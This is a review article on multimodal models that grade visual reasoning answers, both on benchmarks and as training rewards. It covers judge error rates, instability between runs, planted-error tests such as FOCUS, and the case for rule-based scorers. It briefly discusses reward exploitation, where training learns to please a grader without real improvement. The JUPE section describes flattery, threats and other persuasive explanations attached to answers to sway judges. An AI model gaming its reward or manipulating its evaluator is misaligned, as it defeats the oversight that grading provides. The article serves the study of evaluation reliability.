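# Multimodal Models as Judges of Visual Reasoning: Recurring Errors and Rule-Based Alternatives

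## Visual reasoning tasks, model judges and rewards

Visual reasoning means solving problems whose answers depend on what an image or video shows, such as how many blocks are in a pile or where a tangled line ends. A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text. It is also called an MLLM (multimodal large language model) or VLM (vision-language model). Researchers measure visual reasoning with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a method for grading the answers. On many of these benchmarks, another model grades the answers. The same grades can serve as rewards in training, so a grading mistake can affect both a published ranking and the model trained on those rewards.

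Some problems require a text answer. For example, a model is shown a bar chart, asked for the value of one bar, and writes a number. MathVista, a collection of mathematics problems with images, includes such chart questions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) uses problems from MathVista in a test for graders.

Other problems require the model to produce a new image or video. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate 150 mazes, 50 each with square, hexagonal and circular layouts, with red dots marking the start and end. They asked Sora-2, OpenAI's video generator, for a video of a red path joining the dots without crossing the black walls. It solved 20 of the 50 square mazes and none of the others.

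Many puzzles can be answered either in text or by drawing. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, collected 388 puzzles that young children can solve and asked models for text answers. They then adapted part of the set into 280 drawing tasks, named BabyVision-Gen, because people tend to solve a maze by tracing it, and a model that can only describe its route in words may seem less capable than it is.

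### Judges, scorers and reward models

A judge is a multimodal model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. A language model without vision can do the same job when both the answer and the correct solution are text. A scorer is a program that grades an output by fixed, task-specific rules and always gives the same output the same score. Tong and colleagues graded their mazes with a scorer that has two rules. The red pixels in the last frame of the clip must form a continuous line from start to end, and no red pixel may lie where the original image has a black one. A judge for the same task would receive the frame and a written instruction and write back a verdict.

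Both differ from the older kind of learned reward model, which outputs only a number. Yasunaga and colleagues explain that developers build one by adding a small output layer, called a regression head, to a base model to produce the score. A judge doesn't need this layer because it writes its score or ranking as ordinary text. Some papers use "reward model" for judges too. In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) object to the number-only design because nobody can tell from the number why an answer scored well. This can lead to reward exploitation, in which training raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. A judge can write out its reasons, which makes a bad grade easier to spot, though the grade can still be wrong.

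### Three judging formats

The usual formats for model judges come from work on text chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed three in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists them as the common ones.

- **Single score.** The judge receives the question and one answer, and returns a grade, for instance from 1 to 10. This takes one call per answer. Zheng and colleagues warn that the judge may miss small differences between answers and that absolute scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.
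- **Pairwise comparison.** The judge receives the question and two answers, and names the better one or declares a tie. The cost grows with the square of the number of models: eight models make 28 pairs per problem, and thirty make 435.
- **Comparison with a reference answer.** The judge also receives the known correct answer or solution. Graders can combine this with either of the other formats.

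A reference solution helps most when the judge might not be able to solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 treated a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 with a prompt to reason step by step, and in 3 with a reference solution. The test was small and the model dates from 2023, but the result explains why benchmark designers supply a reference whenever they have one.

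On visual tasks, designers must also decide whether to show the judge the image. Judges of text answers often don't see it. The judge for BabyVision's text questions, the language model Qwen3-Max, receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns only "True" or "False". Chen and colleagues report that it matched human graders every time. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a recent benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, adds a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the answer. Its judge returns a verdict and a one-sentence reason for each criterion, and by default it does not see the image or video. The designers want the judge to treat the reference as the truth about the picture rather than form its own view. Such a judge compares one text with another, so if the reference is wrong, its verdict will be wrong too.

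That option isn't available for a generated image, because the answer is itself a picture. In BabyVision-Gen, the judge, Gemini-3-Flash, receives three images: the original puzzle, a solution drawn by human annotators, and the model's attempt. The prompt adds criteria for each type of puzzle. For a maze, Chen and colleagues require exactly the same route as in the annotators' solution, so if the maze has a second valid route, an attempt that takes it would be marked wrong.

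### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader that sorts answers into right and wrong can err in two directions. False acceptance is grading a wrong answer as correct, and false rejection is grading a correct answer as wrong. Suppose a chart shows sales of 40,000 for one year, and a judge grades four answers to the question of what that year's sales were:

| Answer | In fact | Judge's verdict | Outcome |
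|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | correct | correct | right grade |
| 40 thousand | correct | wrong | false rejection |
| 45,000 | wrong | correct | false acceptance |
| 20,000 | wrong | wrong | right grade |

The judge accepted one of the two wrong answers and rejected one of the two correct ones, so its false acceptance rate and false rejection rate are both 50%. Half of its grades are wrong, but the two mistakes cancel in the total, so its score of two correct out of four matches the true score.

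Real judges can do far better than this. Chen and colleagues had annotators with doctoral-level training check all 280 drawings that the image generator Nano-Banana-Pro made for BabyVision-Gen. The annotators found 75 correct and 205 wrong. The judge accepted 3 of the 205 wrong drawings (1.5%) and rejected 8 of the 75 correct ones (10.7%). It agreed with the annotators on 96.1% of the drawings and gave the generator a score of 25.0%, compared with the annotators' 26.8%. The agreement is high partly because the test is hard. Most drawings were wrong, so a judge that rejected every drawing would have agreed with the annotators on 73% of them.

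### Grades as rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt problems and making the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. In the group-based methods now common for this work, the model produces several outputs for the same problem. Each is a rollout. A grader gives every rollout a reward, and the training program compares each reward with the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

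Updating the model then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As Pi and colleagues explain, using the group average removes the need for a second network that estimates how good an output should be, which saves memory and computation. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

Suppose the four chart answers were four rollouts, with a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one. The average and standard deviation would both be 0.5, so "40,000" and "45,000" would each get an advantage of +1, while "40 thousand" and "20,000" would each get −1. The grading errors that cancelled in the benchmark score would still affect training, because it uses each grade separately.

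Reinforcement learning requires many grades. To train a small model on puzzles like those in BabyVision, Chen and colleagues sampled ten rollouts per problem, and a language model judged whether each final answer matched the reference. For video generation, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VBVR-Pro*, sampled 32 rollouts for each of 32 problems, so each batch required grades for 1,024 videos.

A grader computes a verifiable reward by checking an output against known facts of the task, but the two groups apply the term differently. The BabyVision team use it for their own training method, in which a language model does the checking. Xu and colleagues reserve it for deterministic scorers and treat judge rewards as the competing method.

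### How judging came to images

Zheng and colleagues used model judges for open-ended chat because human raters were slow and expensive, and a rule-based program could hardly assess answers to questions with no single correct reply. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

In February 2024, Chen, Chen and colleagues asked in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* whether this would carry over to images. They took 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including charts and mathematics problems, and collected about 17,000 responses from six multimodal models. Eleven models then judged the responses, and six of the researchers annotated responses for comparison. The judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, chose the better of two, and ranked whole batches.

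GPT-4V, the strongest judge, chose the same winner as the annotators in 77.3% of comparisons excluding ties and 63.6% including them. Its scores for single responses had a correlation of only 0.490 with the annotators' scores. These results were more encouraging for evaluating chatbots, where answers are compared in pairs, than for visual reasoning, where the judge usually has to decide whether a single answer is correct.

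Several benchmarks for judges followed in 2025. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) traces their development from the work of Chen and colleagues to VL-RewardBench, which focuses on cases that strong models find hard, and Judge Anything, which also covers generated outputs, video and audio. Yasunaga and colleagues built a test of 5,211 answer pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, and had paid experts label the harder material. The best judges of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72%, compared with 50% for random guessing, and most models had trouble with the reasoning problems.

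The problem persists in newer models. According to *MJ1* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored between 70% and 76% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a harder successor, and the best open models scored about 64%. The two tests contain different material, so comparing their scores does not show that judges failed to improve, and stronger models have appeared since. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) shift the focus from overall accuracy to particular skills, such as finding an error in the middle of a chain of reasoning or resisting a preference for longer answers.

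### How common judges are now

Model judges became the normal way to grade generated images and video. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues compared their own suite with 19 other visual reasoning benchmarks and datasets, and gave a grading method for 18 of them. They list 12 as relying wholly on model judges and five as relying mainly on them, with programmed checks for some tasks or some aspects of the output. Only one, an earlier suite from largely the same group, uses programmed checks for every task.

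The table overstates the reliance on model judges in at least one row, which lists VideoThinkBench, the benchmark that contains the mazes described above, as wholly judge-graded. Tong and colleagues used a GPT-4o judge only for the 1,453 problems that they adapted from text-centred benchmarks. Programs check the 2,200 mazes, geometric puzzles and abstract grid puzzles, and people graded Sora-2's answers to the remaining 496 problems. With that row corrected, a majority of the benchmarks (11 of 18) still rely wholly on judges. The table also comes from researchers who offer a rival method. It covers mostly generated answers, so it is weak evidence of how benchmarks grade text.

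### The case against judges

Model judges became common because they are easy to set up and can be used on any kind of output. Xu and colleagues argue that for visual reasoning this convenience doesn't justify the drawbacks, and that researchers should write a scorer for each task instead. Part of their argument is that a scorer takes far less money and computing time to run. The rest depends on four premises, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

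1. **Judges misgrade visual answers in recurring ways.** Xu and colleagues describe judges that misperceive fine detail, overlook decisive errors or misunderstand the task, and *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that favour plausible wording over what the image shows. The pattern matters as much as the number of mistakes, because random slips partly average out over many problems and a consistent bias does not. The BabyVision-Gen figures are evidence that a judge with a reference image and narrow criteria can keep mistakes rare.

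2. **These mistakes distort benchmark scores and training.** This does not follow from the first premise. Opposite errors can cancel in a score, and a judge that is equally lenient towards every model may still rank them correctly.

3. **Scorers grade more accurately and more repeatably.** Repeatability comes with any deterministic program. Accuracy does not, since a program can apply a bad rule in the same way every time, so this half of the premise needs a comparison with human ratings.

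4. **Training on scorers' rewards works better than training on judges' rewards.** A fair test changes the source of the reward and nothing else. It also needs some measure of improvement other than the scorer that supplied the rewards, because a model can learn to please a scorer just as it can learn to please a judge.

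## Errors judges miss, rules they misread and scores that change between runs

Xu and colleagues support the first premise, that judges misgrade visual answers in recurring ways, with three examples and a rerun test. In each example, three strong judges scored the same output on a scale from 0 to 1. The study's judges include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-plus. Xu and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen. Measuring that requires tests in which researchers plant known errors in good answers and count how many a judge misses.

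### Imprecise perception

A judge's perception is imprecise when the judge reads a visible property, such as a colour, count or position, too coarsely for the task. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks involves additive colour mixing, the way red and green light combine to make yellow. When a model produced a ball of the wrong hue, all three judges gave the output at least 0.80, while the task's scorer gave it 0.40. The judges' scores were well above 0.5, which Xu and colleagues treat as the boundary between a failed attempt and a better one when they compare graders with human raters.

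The answer in this task is the ball's hue, so a slightly wrong yellow that would hardly matter in an ordinary picture makes the answer wrong. A judge that gives credit for roughly the right colour misses this error.

The same weakness appeared when Xu and colleagues trained a video generator with Qwen3.6-27B as its judge. For a few hundred training steps, the videos had greyish backgrounds instead of white, although the foreground objects still mostly behaved correctly. They infer that the judge did not reliably lower its score for the tint. This case is less clear than the one with the ball, because a person might also consider the background irrelevant to the puzzle.

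### Overlooked errors

Some errors make an answer wrong however good the rest of it is. In a task with concentric rings, a model's output changed the sizes and colours of circles that should have stayed the same. The judges still gave it high scores, such as 0.78 and 0.93.

The score alone doesn't show whether a judge failed to see the changed circles or saw them and gave them too little weight. A judge that can't see the change needs better vision, while one that sees it but ignores it may only need stricter instructions. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* separates the two by asking the judge a direct question about the image. If the judge gets that wrong too, the paper attributes the bad grade to perception. If it answers correctly but still accepts a response that contradicts the image, it had the evidence and didn't use it. The paper reports both kinds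 of failure. A plausible explanation attached to a wrong answer can also mislead a judge, as the title of *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) states.

### Misread rules

A judge may also see the output accurately but grade it against the wrong rule. In a pattern-completion task, the scorer gave a model's correct answer 0.94, while the three judges gave it between 0.24 and 0.80. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to judges misunderstanding the task.

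This mistake goes in the opposite direction from the first two. Every judge gave the wrong ball at least 0.80, and the correct pattern received at most 0.80, so no pass mark would accept the pattern and reject the ball. Changing the pass mark can correct for a judge that is too generous or too harsh on every task, but not for one that is generous on one task and harsh on another.

A reference solution and a checklist should help here too. In *InteractScience* (2025), a benchmark in which models write interactive science demonstrations, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, follows a checklist and compares screenshots with reference screenshots. A manual check of 200 of its decisions found fewer than 5% wrong. Its scores matched human scores less closely in Earth science and computer science. *InteractScience* attributes this mainly to crowded displays with many panels and to algorithm diagrams in which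 several states are partly correct.

### Unstable scores

A score is unstable if the same judge gives the same output different scores in separate runs. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At temperature 0 the model takes the likeliest next word every time, so the same input should produce the same score. Xu and colleagues ran six judges repeatedly on the same videos at this setting:

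| Judge | Videos whose score changed | Largest change (on a scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.6% | 0.125 |
| Gemma4-31B | 69.5% | 0.110 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.5% | 0.117 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 80.8% | 0.091 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82.9% | 0.158 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8% | 0.221 |

The scorer gave identical scores every time.

The likely cause is rounding in the computers that run the judge. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cloud services process requests from many users in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change that order. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, the small difference can determine which one the judge writes, and everything it writes afterwards may change. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) lists this among several possible causes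 but did not test which is responsible.

The percentages in the table look alarming partly because they count any change in score, even one from 0.81 to 0.80. Qwen3.7-plus changed its score on four videos in five, but never by more than 0.091. In their comparison with human raters, Xu and colleagues treat two videos as tied if their scores differ by 0.05 or less. Many of these changes may therefore be too small to affect a result, though the largest are big enough to do so.

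Verdicts with only two or three options change less often. Ayyagari had four text-only judges compare chatbot answers ten times each at temperature 0. On 500 difficult chat prompts, the share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%.

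Video may be harder to judge consistently than text. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 43 home videos. Depending on the set-up, the labels for 16% to 37% of the videos changed between runs. The sample is small and the task is classification rather than grading, but the result shows that this model's instability can be large enough to change a label.

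None of this measures accuracy. A judge that gives the wrong-coloured ball 0.80 in every run is stable but wrong. If a less stable judge gives it 0.76, 0.80 and 0.84, the average is still 0.80, twice what the scorer gave. Averaging repeated runs reduces only random error, so it won't correct the scores of a judge that can't distinguish the hues or has misunderstood the rule.

Changes in individual grades between runs don't necessarily affect how models compare. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari found the same models at the top of the ranking in all ten runs. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety in conversations about images, graded the same responses three times and found that most models' average scores barely moved. With Ayyagari's two Claude Sonnet judges, however, the models in the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

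### The FOCUS benchmark

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges miss errors. Its benchmark, FOCUS, introduces one error into each of a set of good outputs and checks whether the judge's grade changes.

The researchers sampled 600 questions about images and 750 image-generation prompts from 14 benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro Image made pictures for the prompts. After reviewing these originals, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each answer to include a specified kind of error. For each picture, it wrote an editing instruction that Gemini 3 Pro Image carried out. Human annotators then compared every altered output with its original. They kept errors that were subtle but should lower the score, discarded those that were too obvious or made no sense, and put harmless changes, such as paraphrases,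 in a separate set.

This produced 4,089 altered outputs: 1,253 texts with errors, 1,844 images with errors and 992 harmless changes. Khan and colleagues count 40 kinds of change, which matches their list of 39 kinds of error if the harmless changes make up the fortieth. The errors fall into eight categories:

| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text: visual grounding | 500 | "labrador" for a dalmatian |
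| Text: semantic interpretation | 178 | candles instead of the oil lamps used at Diwali |
| Text: visual reasoning | 388 | a rise of 12% instead of 15% |
| Text: long-form writing | 187 | a moonlit ride, for a picture of daytime |
| Image: visual fidelity | 510 | a blue car instead of a red one |
| Image: scene coherence | 525 | photorealistic people in a flat cartoon |
| Image: physical plausibility | 477 | shadows that point towards the light |
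| Image: text rendering | 332 | a shop sign that reads "COEFEE" |

Four judges graded the outputs: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. All used their highest reasoning setting, and temperature 0 where the model allowed it. What counts as a miss depends on the format:

- With a single score, the judge misses an error if it gives the altered output the same score as the original. If it scores several criteria separately, every relevant score has to stay the same.
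- In a pairwise comparison, it misses if it doesn't choose the original as the only winner. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders.
- With a reference, the judge sees the original as a model answer and misses if it gives the altered output full marks.

The table gives the percentage of errors that each judge missed, first for text and then for images. "With criteria" means the prompt required separate judgements on points such as accuracy and completeness.

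| Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 32.3 / 46.2 | 44.1 / 53.6 | 41.6 / 53.1 | 40.6 / 54.8 |
| Single score, with criteria | 27.8 / 33.0 | 28.2 / 34.0 | 24.6 / 42.2 | 33.3 / 46.5 |
| Pairwise | 13.1 / 31.5 | 15.7 / 31.8 | 22.8 / 36.1 | 14.3 / 32.8 |
| Pairwise, with criteria | 11.6 / 17.7 | 15.7 / 24.4 | 14.5 / 23.6 | 13.7 / 25.9 |
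| With a reference | 15.1 / 21.7 | 18.7 / 30.0 | 19.9 / 27.9 | 21.8 / 27.8 |

When simply asked for a score, three of the four judges missed more than half of the errors in images. Adding a general rubric made little difference or made results worse. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, missed 47.6% of text errors with a rubric and 41.6% without one.

When judges scored text answers one at a time, they had the most trouble detecting errors of visual grounding and semantic interpretation. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because the altered answers remain fluent and differ from the picture only in a detail. In images, judges had the most trouble with physical plausibility, whether they scored one picture or compared two, and the least with scene coherence. Detecting a shadow on the wrong side requires working out where the light comes from, but a photorealistic person in a cartoon is obvious.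 When judges had a reference image, they had unexpected difficulty detecting misspelled or broken lettering.

The single-score results look worse when harmless changes are considered. Ideally, a judge would lower its score for an error and keep it the same for a paraphrase. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 changed its score for 56% of text errors and 52% of harmless changes. With separate criteria, it changed its scores for 72% of each, so a change in score was more likely but no better a sign of an error. Scoring several criteria gives a judge more chances to change at least one score, and scores can also change between runs of the same input, so some of the apparent detections are probably noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better with the criteria, changing its scores for 72% of text errors and 64% of harmless changes.

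These miss rates don't measure how often judges err on an ordinary benchmark, because the annotators removed the obvious errors, which a judge would presumably catch more often. The judge in BabyVision-Gen, for example, accepted very few wrong drawings. Some of the planted errors are also debatable. In 131 of the 1,253 altered texts, the change either replaces a specific term with a broader one, such as "Tesla" with "vehicle", or leaves out a detail, so the answer may be less informative without being false. Gemini models also produced all the material, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's good results may be partly due to the material's similarity to its own output.

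### Why pairwise comparison does better

Khan and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to notice in a relative judgement. In FOCUS the two outputs differ mainly in the planted error, so a judge that sees both can find the difference and then check which version fits the picture. A judge that sees only one output has to check every claim in it. It also has to give a score, and a small error may not justify lowering that score by a full step, though it can still decide a pairwise verdict.

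But judges usually chose a winner even when two outputs were equally good. With the plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro treated only 15% of the harmless text pairs as equal. Some of its correct choices on pairs with an error may therefore be guesses, but guessing alone would be right only about half the time, and it chose the original in 87% of the text pairs with an error.

A pairwise winner also isn't necessarily correct. If two models both draw an invalid route through a maze, a pairwise judge can only pick one of the invalid routes. Comparison with a reference is more relevant for puzzles with a right answer, and it performed nearly as well as pairwise comparison in FOCUS. But each reference there matched the altered output except for the error, which made the comparison unusually easy. Khan and colleagues repeated the test with new references that paraphrased the text answers or showed a different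 correct image. Gemini's miss rate on text rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. On images, the miss rate fell from 21.7% to 16.5% for Gemini and from 27.8% to 17.3% for Qwen.

Khan and colleagues read the second result as a benefit of visually varied references. In this format, a judge avoids a miss by giving anything less than full marks, so the result could also arise if the judge deducts a mark merely because the two pictures look different. Such a judge would also deduct marks from correct images, but the test of new references didn't measure this.

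### Longer reasoning

Many current models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. Khan and colleagues reran two of the best prompts, one for scoring single items and one for comparing pairs, at low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning helped when a judge scored a single text. For single images, the medium setting worked best, and judges missed many errors at the high setting. In pairwise comparisons, more reasoning generally made judges worse on both text and images. The researchers had no access to the reasoning itself and don't claim to know why. They recommend using a moderate setting and testing it on the intended task.

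### Errors that judges name but don't score

Judges in FOCUS wrote a justification with each grade, and sometimes a judge named an error there without changing the score. To find such cases, Khan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check whether the Gemini judge's justifications mentioned any mistake. Counting those mentions as detections improved the results only marginally, though more for single scores than for pairs. Even this improvement may be overstated, because the judge may have mentioned a mistake other than the planted error.

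So for this judge, most of the missed errors were also missing from the justification. Reading the justifications would catch a few more errors, but it wouldn't make a weak judge reliable. This is compatible with the finding that judges ignore things they can see. A judge may answer a direct question about a detail correctly but never mention that detail in a general assessment, because the prompt didn't direct it there.

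### Errors in reasoning steps

Judges sometimes grade the steps of a solution as well as its result. M-JudgeBench, the test of particular judging skills by Chen, Yao and colleagues, contains 738 pairs of solutions for testing this ability. The researchers took visual questions that several models answered correctly and used a model to plant one error in the steps of a solution while keeping the final answer right. The error was a misreading of the image, a logical flaw or a careless slip such as two swapped digits. The judge had to choose the version without the error.

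In another part of the benchmark, judges choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. The last column below gives results for short solutions from the same model. All figures are percentages of correct choices, and guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Misread image | Logical flaw | Careless slip | Correct or incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 73.6 |
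| GPT-5, thinking | 96.8 | 97.5 | 82.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 97.1 | 70.2 | 54.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | 93.2 | 96.6 | 68.3 | 57.1 |
| GLM-4.5V, thinking | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3 | 95.4 | 76.6 | 57.7 |
| R1-Reward | 79.8 | 79.0 | 63.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8 | 58.4 | 41.3 | 46.0 |

The large models found nearly all the planted misreadings and logical flaws. Small models varied widely, and R1-Reward, though trained specifically as a judge, did worse than the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Thinking before answering greatly helped GLM-4.5V catch careless slips, but extra reasoning tended to hurt pairwise comparison in FOCUS. The effect of reasoning evidently depends on the judge and the kind of error.

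GPT-5 chose the clean version in about 97% of the pairs with a misread image or a logical flaw, but picked the correct solution in only 57% of the pairs in the last column. The texts in the pairs with a misread image or logical flaw were nearly identical apart from the planted error. For the last column, one model had written both solutions in separate attempts. They were similar in style and structure but reached different answers, and the judge had to work out which was right. This fits the explanation for the good pairwise results in FOCUS and suggests that those results wouldn't carry over to comparisons between independent answers.

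High scores for catching misread images don't prove that a judge looked at the image either. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the question is about a family tree of an inherited disease. The altered solution calls a daughter a son but still treats her as female everywhere else. A judge could reject it for that contradiction without looking at the diagram.

Training can reduce some of these weaknesses. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on existing preference data and on new pairs of right and wrong solutions of different lengths. Its overall accuracy on M-JudgeBench rose from 50.8% to 62.4%, but its accuracy on the four subtasks that compare solutions of similar length rose only from 63.6% to 67.5%.

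An older study, *VERIFY* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2025), shows how lenient a judge can be when it scores a single chain of reasoning without seeing the picture. *VERIFY* contains 600 visual puzzles, mainly from China's civil service examination, each with a human-written solution. Three language models, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1, scored how well the reasoning in 40 responses from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, matched the human solutions. o1 had solved only 6 of the 40 puzzles, yet its average scores ranged from 6.35 to 8.35 out of 10.

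Bi and colleagues conclude that the judges rewarded superficial similarity. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't exact because, as they note, a model can reason well for most of a puzzle and still choose the wrong option. They also report that judges gave higher scores when they saw o1's final choice, even though it was usually wrong and the judges had the correct answer. Their figures show this for both DeepSeek judges, but Llama's scores were slightly lower with the choice included.

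### Newer judges

Some successors to the models in these studies see better. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 beat the average young adult at telling generated portraits from photographs in July 2026. That test demands fine perception, so the failure with the coloured ball may become rarer. However, when the researchers reran the test with different practice images, roughly a quarter of the verdicts on individual portraits changed.

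*CodingVBench* (November 2026) uses GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge videos that models make by writing code. The two judges agreed on at least 96.5% of the videos from each of four coding models. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both judges passed nearly every video. For example, each passed 95.7% of the videos from Claude Opus 4.8. At that pass rate, they would agree on about 92% of the videos even if each picked its failures at random, and they actually agreed on 98.3%. VBench, an automatic measure of video quality, accepted only 62.6% of the same model's videos. The judges' agreement can't show whether they or VBench were right, since both judges may be lenient in the same way.

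## When judges follow the text instead of the image

A judge can also accept a wrong answer because it reads well, even if the image doesn't support it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* describes a question that asks for the name of a park when the photograph doesn't show it. One answer says that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and claims that it appears on a bench. Human annotators preferred the first answer, but the judge preferred the second. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the image gave no clue to the name.

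Six models compared pairs of answers with and without the picture in a test of how much judges rely on images. GPT-4o made the same choice as human annotators 66.5% of the time with the picture and 65.5% without it. Removing the picture didn't lower any model's agreement with annotators by as much as five percentage points on either of two benchmarks. The text alone often reveals the better answer, so these results don't prove that judges ignore images.

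In a second, more telling comparison, the researchers split the pairs by which answer was more informative, meaning that it offered more explanation, context or detail. GPT-4o agreed with annotators 85% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% of the time when they preferred the less informative one, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explains only part of this 59-point gap, which was still 45 points among pairs of similar length.

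### Two causes

A judge that follows the text may have misperceived the image or failed to use what it saw. To measure how often each happens, *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* pairs correct answers with copies that contain a wrong visual detail, such as a colour, count or position, but keep the reasoning fluent. A judge should score the correct answer higher. When it doesn't, the paper uses a direct question about the image to identify the cause. The table gives each kind of mistake as a percentage of all pairs.

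| Judge | Misperceived the image | Perceived it but didn't use it | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |

According to the conference slides for *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, following the response is a bigger problem than poor perception. This is true for Flex-Judge, an open model trained for judging, where following the response accounts for 60% of the mistakes, but the two causes are nearly equal for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The method may also overstate how often judges follow the response, because a judge can answer the direct question correctly by guessing. Both judges are small, and the split could differ for stronger models.

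The researchers then made a third version of each answer, with both the wrong visual detail and faulty reasoning. Judges chose the correct answer over this version more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy was over 10% lower when only the visual detail was wrong. A judge can reject an answer for its faulty reasoning without checking the picture, so a test that mixes the two kinds of error can overstate how well the judge perceives images.

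### The JUPE experiment

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* isolates the effect of wording with the JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation) benchmark. JUPE keeps the image, question and answer fixed and changes only the explanation that comes with the answer.

They drew questions from six public datasets of medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke false descriptions. They removed every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong, along with ambiguous questions and poor images, and kept 180. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 of these correctly and 96 wrongly. Each answer then appeared without an explanation or with one of five kinds of text:

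- **Plain justification.** GPT-5.4 mini explains why this is the answer.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** GPT-5.4 mini wrote this together with the answer.
- **Persuasive argument.** GPT-5.4 mini rewrites the reasoning with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts.
- **Generic text.** A fixed passage about examining the image carefully, which would fit any question.
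- **Mismatched reasoning.** The reasoning for a different question in the same domain.

Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer being judged, but not a reference answer. They ranged from an open model with 2 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and the researchers counted the first two ratings as rejections. The table gives the average over the 14 judges.

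| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Generic text | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Mismatched reasoning | 74.5 | 54.0 |

Judges accepted most of the wrong answers even when the answers came with no explanation. Adding a plain justification lowered the share they rejected by 12.7 percentage points, and adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion had no greater effect, lowering it by 12.5 points. The strength of the rhetoric made little difference. Threats, which three language models rated as the most rhetorical technique, had nearly the same effect as a dense list of facts, which they rated as the least rhetorical.

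Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because judges also accepted more of the correct answers. With a plain justification, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and 9 more of the 84 correct ones, which meant about 3 fewer correct verdicts out of 180. If most of the answers had been wrong, the same shift would have lowered accuracy much more.

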